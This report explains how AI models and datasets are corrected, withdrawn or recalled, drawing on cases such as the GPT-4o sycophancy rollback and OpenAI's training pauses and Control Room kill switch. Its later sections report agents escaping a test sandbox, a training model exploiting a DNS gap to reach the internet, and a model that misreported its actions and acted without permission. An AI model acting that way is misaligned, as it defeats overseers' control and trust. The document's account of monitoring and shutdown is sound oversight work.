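# Correcting, withdrawing and recalling AI models and datasets

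## What does it mean to correct, withdraw or recall a model or a dataset?

Correction, withdrawal and recall are remedies for an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the data behind one, that is found to be faulty after its release. The fault may be a mistake in the data, a breach of somebody's privacy or copyright, or behaviour that harms the model's users. Much of the vocabulary comes from the law on physical goods and only partly fits AI. Models and datasets are computer files, which people can copy at almost no cost. A copy works as well as the original, and other people can use it to build new models and datasets that have the same fault. The available remedies therefore depend largely on who holds the copies.

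### How a dataset becomes a product

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as texts, photographs or medical scans, often with labels that people have added. A model is the result of running a learning procedure over those examples. Most leading systems use deep learning, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Data passes through layers of simple connected units, and when the output is wrong an algorithm changes the strength of the connections. After billions or trillions of examples, the model has picked up patterns that nobody wrote down. The connection strengths are the model's *weights*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openness in AI, defines them as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone who has the weights has, for practical purposes, the model.

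Repairing a model is awkward because its weights contain no list of training examples from which a developer could delete one patient's record. The record's influence is spread across a vast set of numbers, even though a model will sometimes reproduce a stretch of its training text word for word. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. *Machine unlearning* is an attempt to solve this problem by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Retraining the model without that data is more dependable. This is easy for a small model but expensive for a large one. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

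Most of that effort goes into pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its general knowledge. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as a large collection of X-ray images for a radiology tool. The developer then builds software around the model to make a usable product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is the system around it, with a chat window, web access and some content processing. Such a system often includes a *safety classifier*, a smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. A developer can therefore address a fault in the data, in the weights or in the surrounding software, at very different costs.

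Users access a model in one of two main ways. A *hosted model* runs on the computers of its provider or of a cloud company working with the provider. Users send it requests and receive answers over the internet, while the weights stay on those computers. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access between complete secrecy and complete openness. For repairs, the level at which the weights leave the developer's control matters most.

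A *derivative* is anything that people make from a model or dataset, such as a filtered or relabeled dataset, or a model fine-tuned for a new task or compressed to run on a laptop. Developers can make a derivative without access to a model's weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher".

### The seven remedies and endings

A *correction* removes or reduces a fault while the model or dataset stays available. For example, a dataset's maintainer might fix wrong labels and release a new version, or a company might add a safety classifier to its chatbot.

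A *rollback* replaces a faulty version of a hosted model or product with an earlier one. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI did this in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A *suspension* temporarily stops access, which may later be restored.

*Withdrawal* ends further supply, but copies that people already hold keep working. *Recall* is the attempt to reach those copies, or other people's existing uses, and get them returned, disabled or repaired. People often say a model or dataset has been "recalled" when its publisher has only stopped offering it, which obscures the harder task of dealing with copies and uses that already exist.

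A *retraction* is a public notice that people should no longer rely on a published paper or dataset. The notice does not itself remove any files. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), a paper on the websites that store test data for AI, includes a sample warning label for a retracted dataset. It notes that researchers often keep using retracted datasets, even in peer-reviewed work.

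Finally, *retirement* is the planned end of a model's service for commercial or technical reasons. A retired model may become as unavailable to users as a withdrawn one, but nobody has found a fault in it.

Researchers also use the word "deprecation", which can cover several of these actions. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), a proposal about benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models), uses it for anything from an update that keeps the sound parts of a test to retiring the test completely, so readers have to check which meaning is intended.

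### Where the legal terms come from

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definitions of recall and withdrawal in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Under point 16, recall is any measure aimed at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of an AI system that deployers already have, or at returning it to the provider. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional purposes. Under point 17, withdrawal is any measure aimed at keeping a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

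Both definitions come from ordinary product law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs how national authorities police goods on sale, defines withdrawal in almost the same words, with "product" where the AI Act has "AI system". Its definition of recall is shorter and covers only measures aimed at "the return of a product" that the end user already has. ERA's *Recall* and ERA's *Withdrawal*, two entries in the EU railway agency's list of terms, show that the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 has the same pair of definitions, with "consumer" in place of "end user". That regulation applies to goods that no product-specific law covers, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency. The AI Act's market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that act under the 2019 regulation. The European Union's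 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall, as a marked-up text of *Article 3* confirms.

The AI Act expands the meaning of recall beyond returning a system to include disabling it or taking it out of service. Return alone is a poor remedy for software because a customer can send back a file and still keep a copy.

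The Act's definition of recall covers systems in the hands of deployers, so a hobbyist who runs a model at home seems to fall outside it, whereas the older law covers a consumer with a faulty kettle. The definition is also limited to "AI systems". The Act treats a general-purpose model as distinct from a system, and a dataset is neither. Whatever duties other articles impose, Article 3 does not define what it means to recall a set of weights or a collection of photographs.

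A correction in the sense given above leaves the product available, but "corrective action" is a broader term. In the 2019 regulation it means anything a business does to end a breach of the rules, and a European Parliament summary of the 2023 regulation counts withdrawal and recall among the possible corrective actions.

### Why withdrawal and recall come apart

A manufacturer withdraws kettles that are still in warehouses and shops, and recalls those already in customers' kitchens. It knows roughly how many there are in each group, and a customer who returns a kettle no longer has it.

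Users of a hosted model don't hold copies of it. The provider's computers generate each answer on request, so supply and use happen at the same time, and shutting the model down ends both. Withdrawal and recall are therefore the same action. Where cloud partners also run the model, they have to shut it down too, but the provider knows who they are.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can control the download page but not the copies. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's reversal of GPT-4o with its release of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which, when they wrote, was being downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. Bengio and colleagues still consider removing a model from such sites a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though determined ones can find a copy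 stored or posted elsewhere.

Corrections are also less effective for open-weight models. The provider of a hosted model can give every user a fix at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people install it. Adding a safety classifier is even less effective, because anyone who runs the model can turn the classifier off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers' choice of release channel and accompanying documents matters especially because no later decision can undo the release.

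Datasets are like weights in this respect, except that a publisher sometimes has a contract with the people who hold copies. One example is UK Biobank, a charity that keeps health data from 500,000 British volunteers. When it opened its data in 2012, it sent researchers copies with names and other direct identifiers removed. In 2021 it launched an online platform where researchers could work with the data instead. New releases now go only to that platform, with a few exceptions, and UK Biobank requires researchers to delete their old copies when their current projects end. In this report's terms, UK Biobank has withdrawn the downloadable version.

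Then, in April 2026, data on all 500,000 people appeared for sale on a website of the Chinese company Alibaba. According to AP's *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026), three Chinese research institutions had downloaded the data legitimately. They lost their access, the listing was removed, and the British government said that nobody had bought the data. UK Biobank also temporarily suspended everyone's access to the platform. These measures did not affect the files on other researchers' own servers.

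The charity needed to recall those files, and *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (Moran, 2026) uses that word. UK Biobank plans to remove downloaded datasets from researchers' possession "as far as possible", with confirmation from the holders and audits, which its agreement with them permits. It can also restrict access to its platform. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* notice announced a phased reopening from September 2026, only for researchers and institutes that had met their obligations, including deletion.

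Even so, according to an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre, around 700 institutions had yet to confirm deletion in June 2026, and no audit can reach the files that have already leaked onto the open internet. Some leaked when researchers posted their analysis code and accidentally included data with it. UK Biobank sent the code-sharing site GitHub about 80 legal requests for removal in the second half of 2025. It says these led to the removal of hundreds of repositories, but Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*, a Polish account of a Guardian investigation, reported that some material remained in other archives for a long time.

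### One fault in four places

Suppose the medical records of a few thousand hospital patients, including their names, got into some training data, and someone noticed only after release. The table compares four different things that could contain those records.

| Where the records are | Who can act | What they can reach | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | The provider, with any cloud partners | Every user at once, through a filter, a rollback or a shutdown | Answers that users have saved; the provider's own stored weights and data; models that others distilled from it |
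| An open-weight model | The developer and the sharing sites; each holder, for its own copy | The download pages; users who choose to install a corrected version | Private and reposted copies; fine-tuned and compressed versions |
| A published dataset | The publisher and the sites that store it; each holder, for its own copy | The download pages; known recipients, especially those under contract | Unregistered copies; parts of the data inside other datasets; every model trained on it |
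| A model that another company trained on that dataset | That company; the dataset's publisher can only ask | The company's own weights, by retraining or attempted unlearning; its users too, if it hosts the model | The effect of the records, until the company removes it; the company's own derivatives; the dataset itself |

Correction and withdrawal work best for a hosted model, though they mainly stop further disclosure. A filter that blocks patients' names leaves the records' influence in the weights, so a cleverly worded request may still extract some of the information. Shutting the model down leaves the weights on the provider's disks. Authorities have therefore sometimes issued *model deletion orders*, which are legal orders to destroy models built from unlawfully obtained or used data. Lawyers also call this algorithmic disgorgement.

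The last row is the easiest to forget. Even if the dataset's publisher found and deleted every copy, the other company's model would answer questions exactly as it did before. That company may not know there is a problem, and if it downloaded the data anonymously, the publisher can't know whom to warn.

A case can also move from one row to another. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the model would become something like an open-weight model, although Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of that kind as of December 2025. UK Biobank moved its data in the opposite direction when it stopped sending out copies.

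### Three questions to ask of any case

How a model or dataset can be corrected, withdrawn or recalled depends on who controls the copies. If one party controls them all, it can act alone and immediately. If the holders are known and bound by contract, the publisher can demand that they delete their copies and check whether they have, though this takes a good deal of time and correspondence. If the holders are anonymous, the publisher can only appeal to them.

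Developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and correcting the original does not automatically correct their versions. Finding those versions is itself a research problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists methods for inferring which base model a variant came from, and for marking weights so that modified copies remain recognisable.

Under the 2023 product safety regulation, a business that believes its product is dangerous must act on the product and inform consumers and the authorities. But the publisher of a free download may have no list of the people who downloaded it, and a posted notice reaches only those who come back to look. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* suggests keeping a permanent page for each dataset, where a notice and the reasons for it stay visible after the data is gone. *Deprecating Benchmarks* would let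 government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organisations publish the notice if a test's makers have abandoned it.

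## How do developers repair or pull back a model they host?

A company that hosts a model controls every working copy, so its main difficulty is finding a measure that matches the fault. A chatbot's answers depend on its weights, the standing instructions that the company adds to each conversation, filters, and the software that carries messages to and from the model. Most quick measures change only one of these.

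O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed an early toolkit for repairing or pulling back hosted models. They use "deployment correction" for anything from blocking one user to destroying the model. They focused on catastrophic risks discovered after release, such as finding that a model can help people design pathogens, but the same tools work on less serious faults. They left out open-weight models, for which developers can't enforce most of these restrictions.

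### From a changed instruction to a shutdown

The table runs from the lightest measure to the heaviest.

| Measure | How fast it acts | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Within hours | Tone and habits | Unchanged weights, so the fault can resurface |
| Add or retune a safety classifier | At once for an existing filter; a new one needs training and testing | Harmful requests or answers that a filter can recognise | Unchanged weights, and the harmful ability for anyone who gets past the filter |
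| Restrict users or features | At once, if the controls already exist | Misuse by particular people; harm that depends on volume or on tools | Unchanged weights, and the fault for everyone who keeps access |
| Roll back | About a day for GPT-4o | Faults that arrived with an update | The older version's own faults; the newer weights in storage |
| Suspend | As soon as the provider cuts access | All use, while the suspension lasts | Unchanged weights, ready to return |
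| Shut down | As soon as the provider cuts access | All use, permanently | The weights in storage, unless the provider destroys them |

The *system prompt* is text that the provider puts before the user's first message, such as an instruction to be concise. The model processes it with every request, so a new wording takes effect almost as soon as it is on the provider's computers. But the prompt only makes some answers more likely than others. The tendencies from training that it is meant to counteract remain in the weights and can reappear in a long or unusual conversation.

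A safety classifier can stop an answer before the user sees it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering out viral genome sequences and code that resembles malware. They would let such a filter act without waiting for a person, because the damage may be done once a user has read how to design a pathogen. Developers usually retune a classifier by changing how suspicious an answer has to look before it is blocked. A stricter setting blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

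A provider can restrict who uses a model or what the model can do. It can block particular accounts or admit only vetted customers on an "allowlist". It can also cap the number of requests per hour, limit the number of exchanges per session, turn off web browsing, or stop customers from fine-tuning the model. OpenAI once blocked all users in Italy, and xAI restricted image generation in its Grok chatbot. These restrictions all depend on knowing who the users are. A provider can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but not the people who use apps built by those customers.

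A developer can also try to train the fault out, which does change the weights. O'Brien and colleagues count this among the feature restrictions. They warn that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards the answers people rate highly, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. Retraining also takes longer than changing a setting, and it produces a new model that needs its own tests.

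A rollback avoids that wait if the developer has kept a working earlier version that does not have the fault. If nobody knows which version first had the fault, the developer may have to pull several at once.

O'Brien and colleagues divide shutdown into taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the model and its data, and banning its return until independent reviewers approve it. The ban is a conditional suspension, and destruction is the only one of the four that removes the weights.

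O'Brien and colleagues cited two precedents. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced toxic messages, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Hardly anyone depended on either. The researchers worried that companies would be less willing to shut down models that other businesses had built into their products. Few cases have tested this with a leading model, although the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline.

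### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best documented of any widely used model, mainly because the company published two accounts of it. The fault was *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

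The fault came from training. OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on examples of ideal answers and then applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so their ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic.

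OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a new model on prepared test questions, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while sycophancy harmed people making ordinary requests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem, and a model that has learned to please its raters will get good ratings from them.

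Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each model by hand before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They talked mostly about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good quantitative results and launched it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm quickly, though it gives no figure. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable while they replaced the model across all of OpenAI's machines.

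Users had the faulty model for roughly three to five days, depending on when the update reached them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first notice about the rollback. Restoring the old version ended the exposure but could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad "personality" as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

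### When the weights are not at fault

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, so rolling back the model would not have helped.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected | Result |
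|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits but weaker answers |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding; a 3% drop on one evaluation |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At the "high" setting, Claude sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen, so Anthropic made "medium" the default after its own tests showed only a slight loss of quality. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and the company eventually restored the old one. The software had worked as designed throughout, but Anthropic had misjudged which default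 to use.

The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can take into account why it made a particular edit. To save time and money, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of its reasons, which explains the odd choices users reported. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because the system had to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in a cache.

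Anthropic introduced the length limits with the new Opus 4.7 model, which tended to be wordy. They capped text between actions at 25 words and, for most tasks, final answers at 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of tests while removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, a method known as ablation. One of these tests showed the 3% drop, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because the figure comes from a single test, it doesn't measure how much worse Claude Code had become overall.

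Anthropic started looking into the reports in early March and removed the last fault on 20 April. This took so long partly because the changes overlapped. Each affected different users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a general decline and were at first hard to tell from the usual ones. Fixing one fault did not end the complaints either. After Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on 7 April, the deletion bug remained for another three days, and less than a week after fixing that bug, Anthropic introduced the length limits.

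The bug was also hard to find because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it hard to reproduce. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. When it later had its own models review the faulty code, with the surrounding code for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

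From the start, customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API), without Claude Code, had no such trouble. When a model works well through one route but badly through another, its weights are unlikely to be the cause.

OpenAI used a system prompt edit as an emergency remedy in April 2025, but a year later such an edit was among Anthropic's faults. These edits can take minutes to make and still affect every user, so they need testing too. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also releases changes that might make the model less capable gradually, after a trial period. More of its staff now use the public version of the program, and the company reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation.

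Some faults are in the systems that run a model rather than in the model itself. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change on 9 July 2025 to the system that manages its computing jobs. Requests to gpt-4.1-mini failed more often for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search function had trouble for about 35. OpenAI rolled back the code and did not change the models. Restoring a few lines of code is much faster than replacing a model across a worldwide service, which is another reason to locate a fault before choosing a remedy.

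### Who decides to stop, and on what evidence?

O'Brien and colleagues wanted companies to settle this question before anything went wrong, so they adapted a four-stage process from cybersecurity. During *preparation*, a developer works out what could happen, sets triggers for action, assigns roles and arranges substitutes for customers who can't do without the service. During *monitoring*, it repeatedly tests the released model, reviews reports from users and the press, and runs automatic checks on requests and answers. During *execution*, it judges how serious an incident is, alerts the authorities and applies the restriction. During *recovery*, it repairs the model, restores service and studies what went wrong.

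In one hypothetical example of a trigger, a company finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting, then keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it. It moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that it has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the accompanying response plan starts when automated monitoring, an employee or a user flags an incident. A team then investigates the cause, contains the damage and reports to outside bodies.

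That is close to the 2023 proposal, but neither case above would have set off a trigger for catastrophic risk. Nobody had set a threshold for flattery, and the Claude Code problem only made the product worse. Both companies relied on complaints and engineers' judgement, and their lasting changes were to ordinary release testing.

O'Brien and colleagues made no firm recommendation about who should have the power to stop a model, but they described an example from manufacturing. Toyota's "Andon cord" lets any production worker halt the line. Amazon has given its customer service staff a similar power to pull a product after complaints about defects. Giving more people this authority makes a needed stop more likely, but it also leads to more unnecessary ones.

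OpenAI's formal arrangement for releases is more centralised. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI has moved closer to the Andon cord for training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with lightweight detectors of suspicious activity inside a model and passes possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue,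 whereas the GPT-4o launch would go ahead unless testers with doubts could make a strong case against it.

### Stopping a model before release

OpenAI introduced this rule after its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company responded that summer and autumn by halting models that were still in training or testing. These halts are sometimes described as product recalls, but the public could not yet use the models, so there was nothing to withdraw or recall.

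Right after the July incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the runs individually and let some resume under tighter controls. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never paused development over safety before. It did so partly because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its risk policy. OpenAI had committed in an internal document to pausing at that level.

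Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes an incident that soon tested the new safeguards. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and used it to query a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work as expected, and staff were unsure whether to end the run. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

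The delay came after detection, which was fast. The rule OpenAI had published a month earlier called for a pause within half an hour of an alert in the most serious class, which would presumably include a breach of network isolation.

OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Meanwhile, the company published guidelines for future training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include an alert system that contacts a person on call and automatically pauses the training run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not models already in use.

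On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central switch for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the switch, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, it sends this number to the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, a monitor or a researcher cancels its permission, and the engines refuse all its later requests. OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers constantly write and change the code for their own experiments, which could easily break a safeguard placed there.

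A cancelled job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. The system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, which causes the delay, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate that delay. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request until it is working again. This *fail-closed* design can interrupt service unnecessarily, but it prevents an unnoticed loss of control.

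As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitoring program has ordered the stop. In September, the delay was in giving that order. Control Room should help with the automatic stop that failed, but it can't settle a disagreement among staff about whether to stop. The 35-second figure also doesn't apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI runs its public models on a separate, more centralised system that already had its own way to take them down.

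OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the switch as part of a longer sequence. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation. Once its own staff use a model, which then has access to internal code and messages, the company focuses on testing the model's behaviour and monitoring it closely. For public release, it adds protections against large-scale misuse. A safety review comes before each move to the next stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the document, notes that OpenAI admits that requiring evidence for these reviews slows its releases.

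On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at long, complicated tasks, and it gave up less often. But according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less reliable in reporting what it had done. It also sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was hard to keep a model within its limits while teaching it to push through obstacles. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this was not the model behind the incident of 20 September.

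As with GPT-4o, OpenAI had a model that did better on many measures but had a problem with its behaviour. This time it held the model back. Its 2025 promise required this, since deception was on the list of problems that could block a launch. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI was under unusual pressure. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* mentions a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents that same week and a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general. OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base, so the weights remain in use for research.

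### The cost of a late stop and of a needless one

Stopping before release mostly hurts the developer. OpenAI described the security work after the July incident as a great expense that delayed its research, and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI also said that the September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues foresaw that a company that stops for safety might fall behind one that doesn't, and they recommended common standards for the whole industry. After the August pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly asked for tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries.

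After release, much of the burden of withdrawing a model falls on its users. Shutting it down can break every product that other businesses have built on it, and O'Brien and colleagues thought that in some industries people could die as a result. They recommend contracts that warn of a possible shutdown and provide for a fallback, such as an older model or a human operator. These contracts do little for people who are emotionally attached to a model, as many were to GPT-4o when OpenAI later retired it.

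All this favours stopping early, but some faults don't show until many people use a model. OpenAI drew that conclusion from the GPT-4o case, where formal test results had generally looked good. Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits the harm, if the company measures more than whether they like it. The company still needs a working rollback for faults that get through.

It is harder to say how readily developers should stop a job, because that depends on how many alarms are false. If most are false, a rule that requires a pause after 30 minutes of doubt will interrupt a lot of harmless work, and staff may begin to dismiss alerts, which cybersecurity teams call alert fatigue. CIOL found that OpenAI had released no figures on how often Control Room had stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistakes.

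## What can be done once a model's weights have been downloaded?

OpenAI's 35-second switch works because research jobs run on the company's own machines. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, most of the measures its developer can still take depend on other people's cooperation.

### How weights spread

The simplest way to spread a model's weights is to post an identical copy, called a *mirror*. A copy that someone develops separately is a *fork*. *Quantisation* compresses a model by storing each number less precisely. *Fine-tuning* produces either a complete new set of weights or a small *adapter*, which works only with the original model. *Merging* combines the weights of several models. These copies and modified versions are separate uploads, often by people the original developer doesn't know, and they stay online when the developer deletes the original page.

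In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped which models were derived from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face, using the tags in which uploaders name a "parent" model. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives, in a family that reached five generations. Eighteen were derived directly from Granite, and only two of those had derivatives of their own.

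Such maps are incomplete because uploaders don't have to fill in the tags. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 60% of Hugging Face's models had no documented parent. By July 2026 the site had grown to 2.9 million model pages, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing where models come from.

Horwitz and colleagues also found that 1,612 of 33,870 source models, from which other models descend, had disappeared, or about 5%. The best-known was Runway's copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which left 3,038 broken references. The count doesn't distinguish models removed for a fault from those removed for commercial reasons. Half of the models with derivatives had fewer downloads than their derivatives combined, so a developer who looks only at its own download figures may badly underestimate how far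 a fault has spread.

Many users also download models from intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. Among models created in the last year of that period, a few organisations that convert other people's models for particular software accounted for over 22% of downloads. A developer with a fix to distribute would do well to contact these organisations first.

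### What earlier withdrawals left behind

Meta ended only the public demonstration of its science model Galactica in November 2022, though Galactica is often cited as a model that its developer pulled. According to Weights & Biases' *Galactica*, a note from that month, the demo had been paused, but researchers kept access and the weights could be downloaded. On 18 November a Hugging Face employee disabled the box for trying the model on its page but left the weights in place, according to the change log of Hugging Face's *galactica-120b* (2022). The weights were still there in July 2026, when Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page gave instructions for running the largest version. In May 2026, Microsoft Azure's *facebook-galactica-125m* page listed a small version in Microsoft's cloud catalogue.

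In June 2022, the model-sharing site Hugging Face blocked downloads from the page for GPT-4chan. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned this language model on posts from 4chan's abusive politics board and let it post there. The block had no effect on the copies that people already had.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 a few hours after releasing it in April 2024 because its researchers had missed a compulsory test for toxic output. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. In a post on Hugging Face, the researchers apologised and promised to re-release the model after finishing the test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had by then posted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

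One hosting company, OctoAI, continued to offer WizardLM-2 under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". It ran its own toxicity test and published the results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. The test was run outside Microsoft, but OctoAI had a commercial interest in the model.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, after the model had been public for almost two years. Researchers had found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION's database, a source of the model's training data, and David Thiel of Stanford wanted such "tainted models" withdrawn. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But the removal came days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California,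 Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public.

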